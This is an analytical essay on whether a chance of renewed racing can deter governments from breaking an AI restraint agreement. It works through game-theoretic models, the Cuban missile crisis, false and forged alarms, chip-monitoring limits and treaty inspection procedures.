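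The floor applies to the chance that the would-be cheater believes in, while the ceilings apply to the chance that the threatener actually runs. The threatener would like its rival to believe the chance is high while the real chance is zero. The rival knows this, so it has good reason to distrust any number the threatener announces. A device that neither side could override would bring the believed chance in line with the real one, but whether anything could serve as such a device in an AI agreement is a separate question.

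### The same limits in the Cuban missile crisis

*Brinkmanship*, a chapter of the textbook *Games of Strategy* by the economist Avinash Dixit and his co-authors, applies this reasoning to the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, and their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, eventually agreed.

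In the textbook's model, Kennedy does not know which kind of Soviet leadership he is facing. A hard-line one would rather have a nuclear war than a humiliating withdrawal, so no threat can make it withdraw. A softer one would rather withdraw than fight, but would most like to keep the missiles in Cuba. The softer Soviets get 2 points for keeping the missiles, −4 for withdrawing and −8 for war. The Americans get 1 for a Soviet withdrawal, −2 for accepting the missiles and −10 for war. These numbers illustrate the argument and are not estimated from evidence.

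They called the floor the effectiveness condition. With these numbers, the chance of war after Soviet defiance has to be above 0.6 to make the softer leadership withdraw. They called the ceiling the acceptability condition. If p is the probability that the Soviets are hard-liners, the chance of war has to be below 0.375(1 − p)/p. When p is below 0.27, even a threat of certain war is acceptable to Kennedy. When p is between 0.27 and 0.38, he has to threaten only a chance of war. Above 0.38, no threat meets both conditions.

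These are Schelling's limits on a different scale. Withdrawing costs the softer Soviets 6 points compared with keeping the missiles, and war costs them another 4, so X is 4/6 and the floor, 1/(1 + X), is 0.6. In the same way, Y is 8/3, and p corresponds to P. The floor is three times as high as in the AI example because the model's Soviets find withdrawal more than half as bad as war. If a government felt the same way about giving up a forbidden AI project, a small chance of racing would not stop it.

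According to the textbook, a player making this kind of threat also has to commit to it, by losing enough control that it cannot call off the disaster afterwards while keeping enough to stop the risk from growing too large. In the textbook's account, the confusion of the crisis made it easy to lose enough control. Officers on both sides followed their own procedures or misread their orders, and once the blockade had begun Kennedy could not be sure of stopping an accident. Confusion is a poor way to limit the risk, however, because nobody chooses how much of it there will be.

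In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) described the same lower and upper bounds but dropped Dixit's earlier assumption that a leader picks the chance of war. They treated the daily risk as something that rises by itself and that a side can end only by conceding. They thought this fitted the evidence better, because both leaders were losing control of events. Well-informed people on the same side also disagreed about the size of the risk by a factor of at least twenty. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent on the day the blockade began. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser in one of the working groups, and his immediate superiors put it between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he later decided that the higher estimates had been right. These were guesses about the whole crisis and not about what would follow Soviet defiance, so they cannot be compared directly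 with the floor of 0.6.

The textbook concludes from this uncertainty that Kennedy had to start with a small risk and raise it gradually until one side gave way. That is sensible when the missiles are already in place and the aim is to have them removed. It is less useful for preventing a breach of an AI agreement, because a risk that starts below the floor invites cheating.

They also showed that a small misjudgment can make a carefully chosen threat fail. Suppose Kennedy believes that the Soviets rate withdrawal at −4 and arranges a 65 per cent chance of war, which is above the floor for that rating. If they actually rate it at −5, the floor is 70 per cent and they keep the missiles.

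## What a return to racing would cost each side

A chance of renewed racing deters a government only if it fears a race. That fear depends on how likely it thinks it is to win, what winning would be worth, how bad losing would be, and how likely a race is to end in disaster for both sides, because AI escapes human control or the rivals go to war.

### Working out X and Y

Measure everything from mutual restraint, which counts as 0. Call the value of winning W, the loss from losing L and the loss from a shared disaster D. If a race ends in disaster with probability r, and otherwise a government wins with probability w, the race is worth

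(1 − r)(wW − (1 − w)L) − rD.

X, as before, is the would-be cheater's loss from the race divided by its gain from cheating unpunished. Y is calculated differently because the threatener has already lost something once its rival has cheated. It is the extra harm the race would do to the threatener, divided by the harm of being cheated.

For illustration, let W and L both be 1 and let the two sides have even odds. A lone cheater can take its time, so give it a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and give a race 20 per cent. The results depend heavily on D:

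| Size of disaster (D) | Gain from cheating unpunished | Loss from being cheated | Loss from a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 1.95 | 4.00 |

When D is 10, X is about 4.4 and Y about 0.4. Cheating is tempting, the threatener would rather be cheated than race, and a more than 18 per cent chance of racing would deter the cheater. This is the situation Schelling had in mind. When D is 4, the threatener loses less by racing than by being left behind, so its threat to race is credible. When D is 20, cheating isn't worth it even if nobody responds.

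With these numbers, a chance threat is useful only if D is between about 6 and 19. If the race were less than twice as dangerous as the lone cheater, no value of D would make the threat useful. Two programmes as careful as the lone cheater's would roughly double the danger, so any further increase has to come from haste or war.

That calculation treats cheating as an attempt to win outright. A breach might be much smaller, such as one forbidden training run. Suppose the cheater gains 0.1 from it and the other side loses 0.1. X is then 8 and Y is 7, even if D is only 4. The threatener would clearly rather accept the breach than start a race over it, and a chance of racing above 11 per cent would deter the cheater. So a chance threat suits small breaches best. A government might well answer a large breach by racing on purpose.

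### Three pictures of the race

People who disagree about whether governments can avoid a race often disagree about which game the governments are playing. The table gives one government's payoffs in three versions of the game, with higher numbers better.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Prefers mutual racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 | 4 |
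| Both race | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and rejects the view that governments face a prisoner's dilemma over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In its account, advocates of racing assume that someone can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else, that national security therefore depends on who gets it, and that the rival is racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, racing is better for each government whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

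Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from much the same assumptions but reach the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task) could disarm a nuclear power, a rival would have a reason to attack before anyone finished building it. If it could overpower armies, it would also threaten its makers once they lost control of it. Whoever controlled it could also dominate their own country, which Katzke and Futerman think would end American democracy. So even the winner might regret winning. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each government prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race.

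In the third version, a government would rather race than accept mutual restraint. It might expect to win, or think the danger is exaggerated.

A government's estimate of the chance of disaster can by itself determine which of the three situations it is in. Let W be 1, L be 0.5 and D be 4, with even odds of winning, and assume for simplicity that a disaster is equally likely whether one side races or both do. If a government puts the chance of disaster below about 6 per cent, it prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. Between 6 and 20 per cent it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 20 per cent in a trust dilemma. If D is 9, the trust dilemma begins at 10 per cent. The odds of winning also matter. When L is 1 and D is 4, a government that expects to win seven times in ten prefers a race as long as the chance of disaster is below 9 per cent, while its rival, which expects to lose, prefers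 mutual restraint whatever the chance of disaster.

The effect of threatening a race depends on these differences. In a trust dilemma, neither government is tempted to cheat, so both need reassurance, and the risk of an accidental slide into racing would only add to their worries. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the sensible reply to a cheater that refuses to stop, so the threat is believable until the cheater offers to settle. If a government prefers mutual racing, the slide would bring about the outcome it wants, so no probability of it is large enough to deter that government.

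Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement would need little enforcement and that inspections could be far from perfect. In their payoffs (the trust dilemma column), a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They attribute this to the wide gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing, but the value of racing while the rival holds back matters just as much. If that value were 9 instead of 2, the gap would be the same, but the government would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of its rival. If it were 9.9, the government would need to be more than 90 per cent sure. The conclusion depends on their claim that a lone winner gains little.

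The claim seems weakest where it concerns power inside the winning country. A voter may fear a government armed with superintelligence, but a ruler who expects to control that government may not. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the United States races despite the danger. American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they accept the 10 per cent risk. The example assumes that nothing restrains China. If an agreement cut the 20 per cent to below 10, the same leaders would stop.

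### Whether a worse disaster deters

It seems obvious that governments will be more careful if the possible disaster is worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails once a race is under way. In Tan's model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy (the leader) pays a cost I. With probability k the system stays under control and yields a prize V, of which the other state (the follower) gets a share S. Otherwise both lose D. Their expected payoffs are

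Leader: (1 − S)kV − (1 − k)D − I

Follower: SkV − (1 − k)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − k)D, is the same for both. A government deciding whether to lead or follow compares the two payoffs, and the loss cancels out. It does better to deploy as soon as

V > I/((1 − 2S)k),

however large D is. A government that compared deploying with nothing happening at all would wait until

V > (I + (1 − k)D)/((1 − S)k),

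which rises with D. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region", because a government there deploys although it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose I is 1, the prize is 3, the follower gets nothing, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the system stays under control. If D is 10, the leader can expect −0.6 and the follower −2. If D is 100, the leader can expect −18.6 and the follower −20. Either way, each side would rather lead. A government would deploy for any prize above 1.25 whether D is 10 or 100, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 3.75 when D is 10, or above 26.25 when D is 100.

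Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that can strike back does not have to strike first to be safe. If it waits, it avoids disaster and its payoff is about 0, so the worse a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. In Tan's race, waiting does not remove the risk of disaster, because someone else takes that risk instead.

The algebra is right, but it assumes that the rival will deploy if the government doesn't. When both sides are keeping a restraint agreement, a government that waits can expect restraint to continue, so the disaster counts against breaking the agreement. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to their having modelled the choice before a race begins. A more frightening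 disaster therefore raises X and makes cheating less attractive, but by Tan's argument it would not persuade either side to slow down alone once the slide into racing had begun.

This would make the slide a more credible punishment, because neither side could safely stop alone. But they could still stop together. In Tan's calculation, a planner who cares about both states counts the disaster twice, once for each state, and so sets a higher threshold for deployment. Two governments that negotiated an end to the race would act like that planner, so Tan's result doesn't solve the problem of renegotiation.

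The result also requires the danger to be the same whichever side deploys. Tan shows what happens when a government thinks its own system is safer. With the same cost of 1 and a disaster of 10, a government that gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's only 70 per cent would deploy for no prize, because doing so would keep the rival's more dangerous system from being deployed. A worse disaster would make it hurry more. By the same formula, a government that trusted its rival's system more than its own would need a larger prize before it deployed. And if two hurried programmes are more dangerous than one, staying out reduces the risk and D matters again. This is why the threatener would rather be cheated than race when D is 10 in the first example.

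Tan notes that the model gives both states the same loss from a disaster, D, and leaves unequal losses for later work. Unequal losses would not change this result. Each government compares two of its own outcomes, so D cancels out as long as a disaster would hurt it equally whoever caused it.

The winner also takes nearly the whole prize in this model. If the follower got 40 per cent of it, the deployment threshold in the example would rise from 1.25 to 6.25. If the follower got half, no prize would justify a rush. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others completely.

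### Slower than a war

A race is a weaker threat than nuclear war, which Schelling could treat as a single disaster, because a race does its harm over months or years and governments can call it off. Suppose racing brings a 1 per cent chance of disaster each month. A would-be cheater faces a total risk of about 30 per cent if it expects the race to last three years, but about 6 per cent if it expects the two governments to settle after six months. With D at 10 and an unpunished gain of 0.45, as in the first example, deterring cheating requires about a 13 per cent chance of a slide into the long race, or 43 per cent for the short one. So a would-be cheater's expectations about diplomacy after a breach may matter as much as its fear of AI.

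A nuclear exchange may leave no time to correct a mistake, but an AI race moves more slowly. Two governments that slid into racing over a false alarm could discover the error after a month, having wasted money and run some risk, and could probably still rebuild most of the agreement. This makes an accidental race less harmful to the threatener, though a settlement that is easy to reach after a false alarm may be just as easy to reach after real cheating.

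Tan argues that reliable monitoring could make waiting safe again for a while. If the leading state knows that its rival cannot deploy for a long time, it can go back to weighing the risk of disaster. But a state that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system, so Tan expects a period of calm followed by a rush to deploy. A race would therefore probably be easiest to call off early, when it has done the least harm and is the weakest deterrent.

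### The cheater's head start

In a return to racing, the side that cheated has a head start. It may have trained a better model, or used AI to speed up its research, while the other side was keeping its promise. A nuclear war that begins with both arsenals ready gives neither side a head start.

A head start improves the cheater's odds of winning, so the prospect of a race deters it less. Suppose W and L are 1, D is 4 and the chance of disaster in a race is 10 per cent. At even odds, each side would expect to lose 0.4 by racing. If the cheater expects to win four times in five, its expected gain from racing is 0.14 compared with keeping the agreement, while the threatener's expected loss is 0.94. A slide into racing would then hurt the threatener instead of the cheater. If D is 10, the cheater would expect to lose 0.46 even with the same head start, so the threat of a race could still deter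 it.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call a race decisive when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and find that such races are usually more dangerous. A decisive race would also make a head start more valuable, which would increase the reward for cheating secretly.

However, a frightened government that has fallen behind can be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain technical knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the strongest technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker, safer version. A stronger version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, a shared disaster −1 and losing −e, where e, called enmity, lies between 0 and 1.

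If enmity is moderate or the trailing state has little hope of winning, that state waits unless it catches up. It cuts corners if enmity is high and its weaker technology still has a decent chance of success. The overall risk of disaster can then be higher than in a close race, and would fall if the trailing state caught up. The leader may also hurry, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

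If a state broke a restraint agreement, the trailing state would be the one making the threat. If it gave up, the cheater would win easily and the threat would have been empty. If it gambled, the cheater would face a more dangerous race than it had planned for, so even a large head start would not guarantee a comfortable win. But the threat would then have force only because the trailing state was reckless, which would raise both sides' expected losses. Enmity never reduces the risk in the model, and a state considering cheating would have more to fear from a slide back into racing if it thought its rival hated it.

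The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that losing is always better than a shared disaster, so it does not cover a government that thinks losing is just as bad. It also implies that making AI safer can encourage racing. In one of its calculations, with low enmity, both states always deploy their strongest technology when each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, but hold off until they know more when the risk is above about 20 per cent. Safety research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both to deploy. It might also weaken a threat to let the situation slide into a race, by making a race look tolerable.

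The threatener could reduce the cheater's head start by keeping chips, data centres and engineers ready to resume work, but that readiness would help the threatener cheat too. Espionage can also narrow the gap. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival might steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. They expect the leader's advantage to be short-lived if a rival can steal the weights. If it cannot, they expect the rival to be more tempted to attack.

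### What calling off a race would not undo

Governments can cancel training runs, readmit inspectors and cut budgets, but some effects of even a short race would last.

Discoveries are probably the hardest result of racing to reverse. Once researchers have found a way to train a strong model with half the computing power, a government can forbid them to use it, but they will still know how. A limit on computing power would then allow a stronger model than its drafters intended, and the next race would start closer to dangerous capabilities. Discoveries can also reward cheating, because after a settlement the side that cheated can shut down the forbidden training run and keep what its engineers learned.

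A model leak is permanent in a different way, because the owner still has the model but can no longer control who else does. Thieves, other governments and criminal groups can copy it, and the two signatories cannot stop this by negotiating with each other. Stafford and colleagues note that criminals have already stolen and used cyberweapons built by the American government. A race makes theft more likely if laboratories skimp on security to save time, and a leaked model could hurt both sides, whichever laboratory lost it.

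Computing capacity built during a race lies somewhere in between. Chips and data centres can sit idle, and inspectors can count them, but a country that added many of them could break the agreement again much more quickly. The two sides would have to either destroy equipment worth billions of dollars or accept less warning of the next breach.

Much of a brief slide's deterrent power comes from these lasting harms, which a settlement cannot undo. They would also make a false alarm damaging. A threatener would want the lasting harm to fall on the cheater, but the harm from stolen models and published discoveries cannot be confined to one side, and the cheater may well come out of a short race with better technology than it had before.

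### How governments rate the dangers

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that officials were much more concerned about losing a race than about having one. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump was using much the same slogan as he did in November, that whoever wins AI wins. It also says that the administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

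The U.S. government's actions are less consistent than its statements. It has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A government convinced that losing meant foreign domination would hardly sell its rival advanced chips. American officials may therefore think L is smaller than they claim in speeches, but the chip sales don't show how large they think D is.

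Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. China's public calls for joint work on safety fit this view, but a country that was behind and wanted its rival to slow down could also make them. Under either explanation, it is unclear what Chinese leaders would do with a lead.

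A government's willingness to run risks is also easy to misread. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. An official who thought disaster 15 times as bad as defeat might still accept a 10 per cent risk of it to win, if the alternative was certain defeat. (With W and L at 1, the gamble is worth taking as long as D is below 19.) The same official could strongly prefer mutual restraint to a race. For X, the relevant comparison is between a race and restraint, but most official statements about winning concern a rival assumed to be racing already.

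Officials may not have thought much about the comparison. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, which is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma because it assumes well-informed governments. A government that signed a restraint agreement would presumably have come to take the danger seriously, but its successor might not. An American president who feared a race could be succeeded by one who expected to win it, and a chance of racing that had deterred the first would not deter the second.

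## Suspected cheating as the trigger

A government would seldom know for certain that its rival had broken a restraint agreement. It might have only a satellite photograph of an unexplained building or a defector's undocumented account. If it waited for proof, the rival could finish the forbidden model first. The escalation would therefore start on suspicion, which could also fall on a government that had kept the agreement.

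Suppose cheating raises an alarm with probability d, and keeping the agreement raises a false alarm with probability f. Nobody can tell at first whether an alarm is true, so every alarm leads to the slide with the same probability, q.

### The floor and the ceiling with false alarms

A government that cheats now slides into racing with probability dq. This takes the place of π in the earlier calculation, so on average it gets

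1 − dq(1 + X).

A government that complies still slides with probability fq, and on average it gets

(1 − fq) × 0 + fq × (−X) = −fqX.

Cheating does not pay when the first average is below the second, which means when

q > 1/(d(1 + X) − fX).

Without false alarms, the term fX disappears. Like accidental slides, false alarms raise the floor because they make compliance risky, so only the extra risk that cheating adds can deter it. If false alarms are as likely as true ones, the floor becomes 1/d, which is never below 1, so the threat fails no matter how bad the race would be.

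If its rival complies, the threatener's average is 1 − fq(1 + Y), by the same reasoning as for accidental slides, and the threat is worth making only if

q < 1/(f(1 + Y)).

If we ignore the chance that the rival cheats despite the threat, the ceiling is above the floor as long as f/d is less than (1 + X)/(1 + X + Y). If X and Y are both 4, false alarms must be less than five-ninths as likely as true ones.

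### An illustrative year

The numbers here are again only illustrative. If X is 4, d is 0.5 and f is 0.05 in a single year, the floor is 1/(2.5 − 0.2), or about 0.43, compared with 0.40 if there were no false alarms.

Suppose the chance that an alarm leads to the slide is 0.45, a little above the floor. Two governments that never cheat would then slide into racing with a probability of 0.05 × 0.45, or 2.25 per cent a year, which comes to about 20 per cent over ten years. This counts only false alarms about one of the governments. If each watches the other and both are equally prone to mistakes, the ten-year figure is about 37 per cent.

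The threat also works only on a government that strongly fears racing. If X is 1, the formula requires q to be at least 1.05, which is impossible for a probability. With perfect detection, a q of just over one half would have deterred the same government.

With Y at 4, the ceiling is 4, so it sets no limit. It would drop below the floor only if Y were above 45, which could happen if the threatener regarded a race as a catastrophe or included the loss of many later years of restraint in Y.

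A government can also change how much evidence it needs before it reacts. If it needs less, it will catch more cheating and accuse more innocent people. The table keeps X at 4 and sets q at the floor in each case.

| How easily the government takes alarm | d | f | Floor for q | Chance of an innocent slide in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On weak evidence | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 48% |
| On moderate evidence | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 20% |
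| On strong evidence | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 7% |

At the floor, the yearly risk to an innocent pair depends only on X and on the ratio of f to d. A government would therefore do better to ignore weak evidence and react more strongly to good evidence, as long as d stays high enough to keep the floor from exceeding 1. With f at 0.05, d must be at least 0.24.

When cheating is rare, most alarms would be false even if the alarm were fairly good. Suppose a government cheats in 5 per cent of years, and the alarm goes off in half of those years and in 5 per cent of honest years. Over a thousand years, 50 years of cheating would raise 25 alarms and 950 honest years would raise about 48, so only about a third of the alarms would be true. If the threat worked well and cheating fell to 1 per cent of years, about one alarm in eleven would be true. If nobody ever cheated, every alarm would be false. This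 happens in the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter's model of cartels, where firms go through price wars of fixed length although none has broken the deal.

So the better the threat works, the less reason a government has to believe an alarm, and the more it will want to drop the matter. If the slide depended on how the threatener read the evidence, the threat's success would slowly lower q.

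### What monitors could count

The evidence on d is best for large collections of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that relies on counting chips. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous access to those sites at first, and the United States and China would also run their own checks.

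An undeclared site's size mostly determines how easily an outsider could find it. The table combines the draft's training-time figures with the physical signs described in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | What an outside observer might notice | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | More than 100 megawatts of electricity, with large transmission lines | Under 3 hours |
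| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container | 117 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) or more if nobody was hiding them. They rely largely on one test, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research. But a government hiding a site would try to make it harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

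Sales records help, but they identify a chip's buyer more often than its location. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, companies have made 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and researchers can trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for 15 per cent of the total, but it does not try to cover smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

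Others are more optimistic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips would still be about 300,000, enough for 30 sites of 10,000 each. A cheater might also spread its chips over many small sites and link them over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret, because several detection methods would work against it at once.

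There seems to be no published estimate of f, but false alarms could easily arise because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw a large, steady current, as AI data centres do. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a secret data centre. Such visits would quickly clear up most suspicions, so f would depend less on satellites than on whether governments let inspectors in.

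A government that explained how it would find hidden chips would teach its rival how to hide them, but if it kept its methods secret, the rival might underestimate d.

### What they would probably miss

Counting chips doesn't reveal improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven in one step, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

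The energy efficiency of chips also improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. If both trends continued, a project that needed 130 megawatts today would need about 27 in a year and less than 6 the year after. A site that is conspicuous today would then be smaller than any the satellite test detected.

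In the illustrative year, no threat is large enough to deter cheating once d drops below 0.24, so an agreement that worked when governments signed it could stop working even if its text stays the same. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research that makes training or chips more efficient. But that ban is harder to check than a limit on chips, and if the ban fails, the chip limits will stop working.

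Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in suspect organisations. A large secret project would probably lose some staff to whistleblowing or foreign recruitment. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to machine intelligence without anyone noticing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban and ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. The ranking is useful to inspectors, but it doesn't give a value for d.

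Chance threats are best suited to small breaches, but monitors are most likely to miss these. The larger X of a small breach partly makes up for this. If X is 8, the threat can work with d as low as 0.16.

### The observability problem

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued more broadly that governments cannot watch each other's AI work well enough for deterrence to succeed. He was criticizing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which each power threatens to sabotage the other's AI projects to deter it from seeking AI dominance.

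Arnold gave four reasons for doubt. Chips, data centres and computing power are the easiest things to observe, but they may be poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost much less than its American rivals. Progress may also come too fast for spies to keep up, and it may happen in many laboratories at once. Finally, spying to measure a rival laboratory's progress looks much like spying to steal its secrets, and may provoke the rival.

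He worried about both false alarms and missed advances. In one of his examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and decides that China is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The Americans sabotage the project and China retaliates. In the other, American agencies miss a new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

A restraint agreement would ease some of these difficulties. A government would have to judge whether its rival had broken a stated limit, rather than how close the rival was to superintelligence, as it must under MAIM. Inspectors could help, and China could declare the chips for its cloud service. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) similarly proposed setting the forbidden line well before advanced AI, at the manufacture of chips or their concentration in data centres. It warned that a line drawn at automated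 AI research invites "salami slicing", in which a rival approaches the line in steps too small to justify a response.

An early line is easier to monitor, but a government can stay within it and still make dangerous progress. If the agreement limited only the number of chips, a laboratory could train a much stronger model on a permitted number without raising an alarm or breaking a rule. Arnold's objection to chips as a measure of progress would still hold, but as a criticism of what the agreement forbids rather than of how well anyone enforces it.

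His point about spying also holds, because more inspection is not always better. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers an American-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Each additional check may expose valuable secrets, but protecting those secrets leaves doubts that domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more checks. If a government refuses the checks, its opponents abroad will treat the refusal as a reason for alarm.

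### Faked and provoked alarms

So far we have treated f as a matter of bad luck. But if an alarm can end an agreement, anyone who wants the agreement to end has a reason to cause an alarm. A company that lost its business because of the limits, a faction within either government, or a third country that profits from the quarrel might want that.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the opposite motive. If governments treated a lack of AI accidents as a reason to relax an agreement, someone who wanted to keep it strict could cause accidents on purpose. Such an act would be easy to hide among other incidents. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious people.

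A forger could set up a front company to buy chips in the rival's name, or run a forbidden training job on data centres rented in the rival's country. It could also invent an informant. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and lets them report anonymously, which protects honest engineers but also makes false reports easier to plant.

Deliberate forgeries do more damage than the formula suggests, because a forger can try again. If each alarm has a 45 per cent chance of leading to the slide, three convincing forgeries have an 83 per cent chance of causing it. Forgery also becomes more attractive as q rises, so strengthening the threat to deter cheaters makes it more useful to saboteurs.

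In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were fakes. President Bush had already cited the claim that Iraq was seeking African uranium, and the American invasion began less than two weeks after the agency's announcement. The uranium claim was only one of several arguments that helped lead to the war, and exposing the forgery did not stop the invasion.

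The parties themselves might manipulate alarms too. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could exaggerate its suspicions as an excuse. A cheater could set off false alarms about itself, for example by heavily guarding empty warehouses, until its rival stopped taking them seriously. The draft allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, so each empty warehouse inspected would also use up one of them.

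### An inquiry before the slide

The obvious remedy is to investigate before anything irreversible happens. Under the draft, a government that suspects another must notify it and the agreement's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the accuser is not satisfied, the council can order an inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

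An inquiry helps if it clears a larger share of innocent governments than of guilty ones. In the illustrative year, if it dismisses four out of five false alarms and one in five true ones, d is 0.4 and f is 0.01. The floor for q rises from 0.43 to 0.51, but the chance that an innocent pair slides within ten years falls from about 20 per cent to 5. The inquiry could clear half of the detected cheaters and still reduce the risk to the innocent. It defeats deterrence only if it dismisses more than about 58 per cent of the true alarms, because the floor for q then exceeds 1.

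Those figures assume that the delay does not help the cheater. In the six days the draft allows for explaining and opening the site, 10,000 H100-equivalents could do about five times the forbidden amount of computation. If the delay doubled the cheater's gain, X would fall from 4 to 2 and the floor would rise to 0.85. The delay matters less for a much larger run. The same site would need about four months to do a hundred times the forbidden amount, so a week's inquiry would probably catch it before most of the work was done. An inquiry is therefore least risky when the breach is large and slow. It would work better if the accused switched off the suspected site while inspectors travelled there, and an innocent government would lose only a few days of computing.

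A more basic weakness of the draft is that its council can order an inspection only by consensus, so while the United States and China are the only members, each could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Even with that rule, no member is known to have demanded such an inspection since the convention came into force in 1997.

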